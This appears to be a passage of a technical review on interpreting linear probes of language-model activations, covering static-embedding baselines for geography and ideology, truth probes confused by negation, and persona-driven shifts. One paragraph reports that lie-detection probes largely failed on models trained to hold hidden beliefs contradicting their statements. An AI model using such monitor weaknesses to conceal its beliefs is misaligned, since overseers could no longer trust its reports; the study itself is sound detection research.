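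This procedure used no coordinates, yet one axis of the plane correlated with longitude and the other with latitude. The correlations were 0.61 and 0.32 for the *Wall Street Journal*, and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. The map was rough, and as *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) notes, it gave only relative positions. A copy with north and south reversed would have fit the word counts equally well. A probe doesn't have this problem, because its labels specify which way is north.

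The method also works for fictional places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) applied it to Tolkien's novels and found that word statistics predicted the locations of cities in Middle Earth. This information came from the narrative alone, since no other texts about trade or weather could have contributed.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared static embeddings with language models directly. They used 3,527 cities, the early transformers BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and Word2Vec, the static embedding that Mikolov and colleagues developed. For each one they trained a linear probe for coordinates and a second probe on shuffled coordinates, and reported how much smaller the real probe's error was:

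$$1-\frac{\text{error on real coordinates}}{\text{error on shuffled coordinates}}$$

For cities, a linear probe scored 0.50 on Word2Vec, 0.56 on the larger BERT model and 0.36 on GPT-2. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the best score, at 0.67. Average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, so none of these maps was precise. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this result and, according to Barenholtz, discounted it as limited to a few hundred cities and small models. The models were small, but the number of cities was larger than that. Gurnee and Tegmark did not try static embeddings on their own lists.

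### Fixed vectors for the same names

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz tested linear probes on three static word embeddings. Each name's vector was the average of the vectors for its words, so "Dallas County" was halfway between "Dallas" and "County". The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of world places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death of historical figures, compared with about 0.9 and 0.8 for Llama-2 models. Static vectors therefore account for over half of Llama-2's score, but Llama-2 still has a clear lead.

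Part of that lead could come from identifying what a name refers to. An averaged vector is the same for two towns called Springfield, and it cannot show that a first name and a surname together refer to one composer. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers only the held-out items that have such a vector. The column for order within countries gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude after subtracting each country's average from both.

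| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Order within countries | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 124 |
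| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors did better than Pythia on year of death and about as well as Llama-2-7B. They matched Pythia's R² on coordinates, but Pythia's median error was less than half theirs. R² is based on squared errors, which give the most weight to very large misses, so Pythia was probably much closer for a typical place but badly wrong more often.

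The comparison also favours the article vectors because they start with the correct place or person, which a transformer has to identify from the name, and because they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the lists of names. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the score once the right entity is known.

Some of the probe's accuracy comes from processing in Llama-2-7B's layers. Averaging the model's input vectors over a name's tokens, before any layer has processed them, gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, no better than a static embedding. The later layers raise both to 0.88. But most of the gain is in placing names in the right country or century, and a predictor given only the true country scores higher than Llama-2 does.

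To see how far the two kinds of vector overlap, Barenholtz used a linear map to predict Llama-2-7B's activations from the static vectors, then subtracted the prediction. This removed at most a third of the variance, but the probe's R² for the coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions barely changed R². Most of the information the probe uses from Llama-2 is therefore also available from static vectors.

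A second subtraction gives more support to the view that the information comes from the model. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict, R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected. Yet a new probe trained on what was left ordered places within their countries better than the original probe had. The correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude, probably because differences between countries dominate the squared error and the original probe was fitted mainly to those. Subtracting the remaining static structure as well lowered the correlations only to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. Llama-2-7B's activations therefore contain some geographic information that neither the country nor these static vectors provide, although membership in states and provinces could explain part of it.

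Barenholtz also looked for the words that account for the static map. The vectors for eastern place names were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western place names were closer to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". Southern place names were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". None of these words gives a location, but a place name's similarity to one such word correlated with the place's coordinates at up to 0.45.

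### Pain and emotion

The same check applies to claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) reported a "pain axis" in 25 open models, based on sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". A direction built in the same way from Barenholtz's averaged static vectors separated pain from fear, sadness-like states and neutral sentences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models and 0.73 for keyword counts. The models had a clearer advantage on intense positive experiences, which they always separated from pain, while the static direction reached an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71.

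One argument for a specific pain axis was its low average cosine similarity with the fear direction, 0.12. But Tagliabue and colleagues had computed the pain direction by subtracting an average that included the fear sentences, which automatically removes much of the overlap. They later showed that the similarity rises to 0.58 with neutral sentences as the baseline. The same change raises it from 0.05 to 0.61 in GloVe, where there is no model that could feel or represent anything, so the low overlap was a result of the method.

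For emotions, the evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion or use a synonym. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written under the same rule about 12 emotions. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of held-out stories, compared with about 8% by chance. A direction made only from the word for the emotion, such as "grief", still identified 28% to 33%. The rule still allows other words associated with the emotion. In Reddit comments written by people, removing every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUC by only about one point.

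Fixed word vectors cannot explain some findings about sentiment and emotion, such as the change of sign that GPT-2 shows in "You never fail". Averaging word vectors also cannot reproduce the results of tests that change one quantity and keep the wording almost constant. Sofroniew and colleagues included such tests for Claude, and these results are better evidence about the model than the decoding scores.

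### Party and speech

Static vectors also carry political information. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, defined a liberal-to-conservative direction in a static embedding of Google News and projected the names of US presidents, vice presidents and candidates onto it. Everyone except Jimmy Carter fell on their own party's side. The test covered only party affiliation, for a short list of very famous people.

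Rheault and Cochrane (2019), in *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora*, trained a small network on speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016. The network predicted each word from the 20 words on either side of it, plus a label for the speaker's party and the Congress, so each combination of party and Congress got its own vector. From 1921 on, the vectors' positions along their main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.92 with the parties' average DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on votes, although the network was not trained on any votes. Terms such as "free enterprise" and "bureaucracy" were near the right-hand end of this direction, and "civil rights" and "decent housing" were near the left-hand end.

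With only two parties, a high correlation could simply reflect that Democrats and Republicans use different words. But for the House, the vectors put 86% of all pairs of groups in the same order as the votes did. About half the pairs compare a Democratic group with a Republican one. If the vectors ordered all of those correctly and the rest at chance, they would score about 75%, so they must also capture some of each party's movement over time.

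Neither study covers the 552 politicians that Kim and colleagues used, so neither shows how close a static embedding would come to their correlation of about 0.85. The comparison would be easy to run, at least for politicians whose names appear often in the training text. The transfer from lawmakers to news outlets needs the same baseline, because an outlet's name also tends to appear near particular words.

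### The argument over world models

Gurnee and Tegmark describe their results as evidence for "the basic ingredients of a world model". They conclude that language models learn a more coherent set of representations grounded in the real world, rather than a huge collection of superficial statistics. Feuerstein and colleagues present their axes for time and place as a further sign of grounded representations. As a control, they build the axis from randomly chosen texts, which should destroy the ordering if it is real. This guards against orderings that arise by chance in high-dimensional space, but static word vectors could pass the same test.

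Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy, even on held-out names, cannot show whether a language model has a world model or only "superficial statistics", because static word vectors, which represent those statistics, reproduce much of the result. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. The argument is convincing for the published probe scores. It is less convincing for Llama-2's better precision and its ordering of places within countries, which Barenholtz accepts could reflect either richer associations or something different in kind.

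Recent comparisons in other areas also find more information in language models than in simpler text representations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to classify which capabilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got 60% of these completely right, compared with 39% for a classifier that only counts words and 37% for one that uses sentence embeddings. On ordinary requests, the probes scored 94% and the other two classifiers scored 83% and 84%. The probes' advantage was larger on the misleading requests, as one would expect if the model represented more of the meaning. But the probes' accuracy also fell by 34 points, so much of their score on ordinary requests had depended on wording.

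*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compares the pattern of similarities between words across several language models. The models' patterns matched each other much more closely than they matched those of Word2Vec or GloVe. They matched less closely when the researchers put the words into the wrong contexts, and this drop was larger in deeper layers. Context therefore contributes a lot to what the models share. The shared part may still not reflect the world, since models trained on similar text could also learn the same richer associations.

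### When associations form a map

The argument depends on a record of word associations and a map being different things. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They observe that how often two months are mentioned together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and prove that this regularity makes the months' word embeddings form a circle.

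Word statistics alone can lead an embedding to arrange the months correctly in a circle, as a simplified case shows. Suppose that the association between two months, measured against what chance would give, is cos(30° × n), where n is the number of months separating them. It is then 0.87 for neighbours, 0 for months three apart and −1 for months six apart. A word embedding is fitted so that the dot products of its vectors match such associations. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have exactly these dot products, so the most compact record of the associations is a circle with January next to December.

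Karkada and colleagues use the same kind of regularity to explain why historical years form a smooth line and why a linear probe can read latitude and longitude. The circle of months remained after they removed every sentence that mentions two months together. They prove that this should happen if a hidden variable, such as the time of year, shapes the statistics of many words at once. January and February still resemble each other because both appear with words for snow and cold. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and tests it on chords in Bach's chorales. The predicted positions on the circle of fifths had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the observed ones.

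So a map can be a compressed record of associations, provided that position in the world shapes those associations. People may form maps this way too. In the Tolkien study, readers of the novels placed the cities about as well as people who had memorised a map. A model's geography may therefore still be a map even if it comes only from word statistics.

A map should still do things that a list of associations cannot. It should extend to regions missing from the probe's training data, but the probes on Llama-2-7B and Pythia failed at this when Barenholtz left out whole continents. It should also be possible to update it with new information. Barenholtz recommends testing items whose location differs from what their names and the words around them suggest. For example, a prompt could place an invented town, New Palermo, 200 km north of Oslo. Averaging the vectors for "Palermo" and "Oslo" would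 put it around Germany, at about 49 degrees north, whereas a model that represents positions should put it at about 62.

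## Which concept has the probe found?

The New Palermo prompt works as a test because it separates a place's position from the associations of its name, which are correlated for nearly every real city. Any set of labels leaves some properties correlated, and a probe can use whichever is easiest to read from the activations. An ideology probe might therefore succeed by detecting party, much as a latitude probe can succeed by detecting which country a place is in.

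### What party alone would score

The ideology probes of Kim and colleagues reached rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.86 using single attention heads, and up to 0.885 with 32 heads averaged. A calculation that is not in their paper shows how high a correlation a probe could reach from each lawmaker's party alone.

Assume that every Democrat scores below every Republican, and that Democrats hold a share $p$ of the seats. Rank the lawmakers from most liberal to most conservative, and rescale the ranks to run evenly from 0 to 1. The Democrats then fill the ranks from 0 to $p$, averaging $p/2$, and the Republicans fill the rest, averaging $(1+p)/2$. These averages are 1/2 apart whatever $p$ is.

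Now let the probe output 0 for every Democrat and 1 for every Republican. The outputs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the evenly spread ranks have one of $1/\sqrt{12}$. The covariance between outputs and ranks is $p(1-p)$ times the gap of 1/2. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the Spearman correlation:

$$\rho=\frac{p(1-p)/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

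This is 0.87 for an even split and 0.85 for a 60–40 split. A probe that gave every Democrat the same score could therefore match most of the published figures.

However, this only works if the probe gives everyone in a party exactly the same output. A ridge regression gives each lawmaker a slightly different output, and Spearman correlation ranks those outputs however small the differences are. If the probe separates the two parties perfectly but orders lawmakers randomly within each, the correlation drops to $3p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one party's share of the lawmakers. For an even split, that is 0.75. If the parties are equal in size and the probe has an average rank correlation of $r$ within them, the total is $0.75 + 0.25r$.

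| What the probe's output reflects | Expected correlation, even split |
|---|---|
| Party, with one value per party | 0.87 |
| Party, with random order within each party | 0.75 |
| Party, with a correlation of 0.4 within each party | 0.85 |
| Party, with a correlation of 0.5 within each party | 0.88 |

The published figures correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 within parties, so the probes probably order lawmakers within their own party, but only moderately well. This estimate assumes that the parties don't overlap. It would generally be higher if they did, or if the probe placed some lawmakers with the wrong party, because party would then contribute less to the overall correlation.

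Measuring the correlation within each party directly would be better. Even if it were clearly positive, the probe might be detecting how strongly a name is associated with a party, which is probably weaker for moderates. Transfer to news outlets has the same limitation. The best test cases would be lawmakers who vote against their party's usual position. Recent Congresses have very few, but those of the 1960s had many conservative southern Democrats.

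### Two concepts, one set of labels

An invented example shows how a probe ends up with one concept or the other. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for the author's party (+2 for Republicans, −2 for Democrats) and another for the text's slant (+1 for right, −1 for left). In the training data, every Republican writes right-leaning text and every Democrat writes left-leaning text, so a label of +1 or −1 could stand for either property. A ridge regression with a weak penalty picks the smallest weights that fit, which are about 0.4 for party and 0.2 for slant.

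Then a Republican argues for a higher minimum wage. The activation is (2, −1), so the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the probe classifies the text as conservative. If slant had been the larger coordinate and party the smaller, the score would have been −0.6. The labels are the same in both cases, so what this probe detects depends on which property varies more in the activations.

A researcher can break the correlation between party and slant by adding left-leaning texts by Republicans and right-leaning texts by Democrats, and labelling every text by slant. The best weights then become 0 for party and 1 for slant.

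For some concepts, it is hard to find examples that separate the concept from others that correlate with it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare truth probes to an image classifier that has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand, and so labels a cow on sand as a camel. They argue that truth is a harder case because researchers can train only on statements that they can label with confidence. Such statements, if they are true, tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on them as one that detected truth. To tell the two probes apart, researchers would need statements that they are sure are true but that few people believe.

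### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested truth probes on LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell. The probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers, so the results concern the choice of labels more than linearity. They trained the probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on a topic left out of training and on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers of LLaMA 30b, and chance accuracy is about 50%.

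| Test statements | Negations in the training data | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not negated | none | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | none | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that detected truth would have stayed near 82% on the negated facts, while one that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, because its answers would have stayed the same when the correct answers flipped. The actual results lie between these but closer to 18%. The probes may have responded partly to whether a subject and a description usually go together, as "earth" and "orbits the sun" do, even when the sentence contains "not".

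Holding out a whole topic did not reveal this problem because no topic contained many negations. Testing on a held-out group can distinguish rival concepts only if they give different labels to some of its examples. When the training data included negated statements about companies as well as the original facts, accuracy on the negated facts rose by 12 to 23 percentage points but remained far below accuracy on ordinary facts.

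Another approach does without truth labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. If the probe's outputs for the pair are $p^+$ and $p^-$, the method minimises the average of

$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. A perfect truth detector reaches a loss of zero, but so does a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, they mostly got the second kind of probe. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for statements and 0.04 for negations, although only about half of each were true. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible under this method. They got these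 results even though they had normalised the activations to hide the grammatical difference, as Burns and colleagues recommend.

A better normalisation might fix that failure, but it would not solve the general problem, because many concepts are logically consistent. For example, the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1.

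Some statements, such as "France is hexagonal", fit neither "true" nor "false", but a two-way probe has to assign one of those labels anyway. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes.

### Matched controls and new combinations

Training a probe on matched pairs of sentences rules out some rival concepts. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty, in the open model OLMo-2 1B. Each moral sentence had a neutral partner of similar length, structure and topic, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising a topic such as hospitals.

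The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. This could mean that the model represents moral content in general, or that any probes that separate striking sentences from neutral ones have similar directions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes for a set of non-moral concepts in the same way, and their average similarity was only 0.013. The overlap is evidently not a by-product of the method, but this control does not rule out that it reflects emotional intensity.

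Testing a probe on a new kind of text can reveal that it may have found a different concept, one nobody controlled for. Most lie detectors rely on lies induced by a prompt, so a probe could detect signs of the prompt's influence instead of a conflict between what the model says and what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detected prompted lies better in more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

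Compositional generalisation is a stricter form of transfer, in which a probe is tested on new combinations of familiar features. One might train a probe on left-leaning texts about taxes and right-leaning texts about immigration, then test it on right-leaning texts about taxes and left-leaning texts about immigration. A probe that had learned topic instead of political leaning would get every test item wrong, even though it could score perfectly on held-out texts of the original kinds. In earlier work on images by Schott and colleagues, the representations of pretrained networks often failed to generalise to new combinations, even within a single domain. Kutluozen and colleagues cite this work and conclude from it that good decoding within the training range can mislead.

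In language, the direction for a combination of concepts may be only partly built from the directions for its parts. Reblitz-Richardson trained 15 more probes on dilemmas that set two moral concerns against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The probes' average accuracy was 94.2%. Each dilemma's direction overlapped with the plane of its two component directions 2.7 times as much as with the plane of a mismatched pair, but most of the dilemma's direction lay outside the plane of its components.

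Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral conflict itself. Noise could produce a similar result, since each of these probes had 2,048 weights and there were only 20 pairs of sentences per dilemma type. In either case, adding a probe for care to a probe for authority would not give a good probe for conflicts between them.

### "Factual" answers that change sides

All these tests compare one set of texts with another. The same question can also get a different reading at the start and at the end of a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with either answer already filled in. They trained a logistic regression on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was factual. To summarise the results for a set of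 questions $q_i$, they added up the differences between the probe's scores $\phi$ for the factual answer $a_i^+$ and the non-factual answer $a_i^-$:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

The margin is positive when the factual answers are on the "factual" side of the probe, and negative when the two kinds of answer have switched sides.

In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model to reverse its answers because it was opposite day, and showed it two examples. The model's accuracy on general questions dropped from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe's margin became negative. The probe's direction had apparently tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. They then broke this correlation by adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, and used the new probe in their main experiments.

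The new probe also failed on replays of two longer conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on general questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The table gives the accuracy of the model's own answers, which changed in a similar way.

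| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. When two speakers argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each part. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margin very little. The margin recovered substantially but not completely after a final exchange in which the model criticised its own statements about chakras.

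Lampinen and colleagues doubt that the model changed its beliefs and suggest that its representations adapt to the role it is playing. If so, the direction may have had the same meaning all along, and "factual" may have been the wrong name for it. It may instead represent "what the current speaker holds to be true". On opposite day, the speaker knows the real answers and reverses them as a game. In the chakra conversation, the speaker sincerely asserts the claims, and in the story nobody does. This description fits the main results, but no experiment has tested it against others. The evidence also comes from a small number of conversations, and the factual answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, more so than those about chakras.

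The chakra conversation also changed the effect of steering. A direction that made "Yes" more likely without a conversation made it less likely for the chakra questions after that conversation. In the consciousness conversation, the effect of steering stayed the same. A successful test in one long conversation therefore doesn't show that the direction will work in another.

### One sentence of persona

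A much shorter prompt can have a similar effect. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond "as an American liberal Democrat" or "as an American conservative Republican". They compared these personas with an empty system prompt and with a request to respond as a helpful assistant. Under each condition, they recorded activations for 9,493 common words and computed 33 directions, including liberal–conservative and good–bad, each from ten pairs of opposites.

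Without a system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative direction was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad direction (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" also tended to be nearer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and under the conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" did (0.79).

The change was systematic. Across all pairs of directions, the differences between the two personas had an average correlation of 0.84 between any two of the eight models tested, and of 0.64 with the differences between static embeddings trained on liberal and on conservative texts.

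Kozlowski and colleagues then tested fixed probes for truth and morality, which they trained without a persona. They trained the truth probes on uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia, and the morality probes on everyday actions such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. Three kinds of classifier, including an ordinary linear probe, reached 94% to 99% accuracy on held-out statements and about 99% on actions. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that a truth classifier based on a sparse autoencoder fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

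On contested claims, the readings depended on the persona. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona, 98% under the liberal persona and well below 50% under the conservative one. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across classifiers from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. The probes and statements stayed the same, so the differences came from the activations.

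As in the chakra conversation, the probes' output stayed stable for ordinary facts but changed with the persona for disputed claims. These probes read the last token before the model's reply, so they may detect whether the model is about to agree with a statement. This could explain the stable output, since both personas agree with the truth on uncontroversial facts. The differences between personas in the 33 directions were also largest at this token, and about half as large when the researchers averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt. A truth probe that reads earlier tokens might therefore be more stable, but the researchers did not report this comparison for the probes.

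The problem also affects concepts other than truth and politics. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) finds that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the model's persona when the direction is extracted, and that these differences match differences in how well probes work. The format of a question can matter too. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted vectors that drive a model's performance on a task, and found that those from open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same task were nearly perpendicular. It also identified a second kind of vector that was more stable across formats. *Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025) examines generalisation for both probing and steering.

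### Useful within its range

A probe can be useful without capturing a universal concept. A company that sorts product reviews needs a probe that works on those reviews, and whether the probe detects tone or vocabulary makes little difference. The truth probes of Kozlowski and colleagues were also reliable on ordinary statements, even when the model was playing the role of a partisan.

Training a probe on more varied data can make it work in more contexts. Adding opposite-day examples made the factuality probe work on opposite day, and adding negated statements about companies helped a little with negated facts. *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* takes a more systematic approach, splitting a concept into one direction shared across contexts and others specific to each context. But the probe trained with opposite-day examples still failed in the chakra conversation,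 so success in the contexts researchers have thought of is weak evidence that a probe will work in others.

The reply is reasonable for prediction, but it doesn't support the claim that the model represents truth or ideology, because that claim is about what the direction tracks when the features that usually occur with truth or ideology are absent. The reply is also little help in building a lie detector. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, such a probe is meant for statements whose truth nobody knows, which its training data has to leave out.

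Users of a probe also need to notice when a conversation has moved outside the range where the probe works. One safeguard is to occasionally insert questions with known answers about the conversation's topic and check that the probe still gets them right. General science questions would not have been enough in the chakra conversation, because the probe would have got them right while the answers about chakras were reversed. On contested political topics, there is often no agreed answer to compare with.

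## Does the model use what the probe reads?

The rest of the model may not use a concept that a probe correctly finds in an activation. In Llama-2, some attention heads in the last third of the network are among the best predictors of a lawmaker's ideology, yet steering them barely changes the generated text. Lee and colleagues draw this distinction between forming a representation and using it.

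Activations often contain information that the output doesn't depend on, because the residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers have added to it. For example, the vector for "walked" contains the past tense, which stays in the stream whether or not the next word depends on it. Deleting it would take extra computation, which training favours only if the information makes predictions worse.

### Tense in a task without tense

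Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks on data filtered so that a chosen property could not help with the task. The networks had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In one version, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of unfiltered pairs.

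They then trained a small nonlinear probe to tell past from present in new sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.9% after training on the unfiltered pairs and 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs only. Chance is 50%. The results for whether the subject was singular or plural were similar, at 79.5% and 78.8%.

Much of the information came from the static word embeddings that the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, so it had mostly measured what was in the embeddings rather than what the task required.

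Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the network's vectors were smaller. Large language models have much more room for irrelevant information than these networks did. But a model that predicts all kinds of text will need tense for some of it, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular output depends on tense.

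### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and measuring what the model could no longer do. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers on what was left until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations.

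The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Before the researchers removed any directions, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This was easy because the word itself was in the input. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
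|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy (guessing gives 59%), but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal (0.085), although six is too few to say much about the general relationship.

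Removing grammatical relations caused the largest loss in the table, but the result is one of the least informative. Doing so removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage. The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is much better. Removing the 12 types caused a loss of 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions, and the errors were of the expected kind. In a harder version of the task, with the word hidden, accuracy on words like "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict content words where grammar requires function words, such as "rotate" in place of "and".

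The finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. With the word hidden, removing the boundaries from that layer lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than the control did, and removing them from the middle layers lowered it more. BERT may have used the boundaries earlier and retained them in the last layer.

### The direction that reads and the direction that varies

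Amnesic probing removes the directions that a classifier reads, but the activations can vary with the concept along a different direction. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is the signal $s$ plus some noise $d$, and its second is $d$ alone. The best decoder is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and leaves $s$. But a change in $s$ affects only the first coordinate, so it moves the activation along (1, 0).

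| Signal | Noise | Activation | Decoder score | After removing (1, −1) | After removing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | (3, 2) | +1 | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) |
| +1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | +1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) |
| −1 | +2 | (1, 2) | −1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| −1 | −2 | (−3, −2) | −1 | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) |

Removing the component along the decoder leaves some of the signal. A threshold of 2 on either remaining coordinate still classifies three of the four cases correctly. Elazar and colleagues had to repeat the removal because of this leftover signal. Removing the component along (1, 0) deletes the signal in one step.

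The difference also matters for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the activation in the third row changes the signal from −1 to +1 and gives (3, 2), the activation in the first row. Adding (1, −1) changes the decoder's score by the same amount, but it also changes the second coordinate and gives (2, 1), an activation that never occurs. If the second coordinate, which is noise for decoding this signal, represents the topic of the text, steering along the decoder would change the topic as well.

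Brain researchers face the same problem when they interpret the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this two-channel case as their first example, with heartbeat as the noise. They warn that a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place. Their correction multiplies the decoder's weights $W$ by the covariance matrix of the data, $\Sigma_x$, and by the inverse covariance of the decoder's outputs, $\Sigma_{\hat s}$:

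$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

Each entry of $A$ gives the average change in one coordinate when the decoder's output rises by 1. In the example, the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, so

$$\Sigma_x W = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

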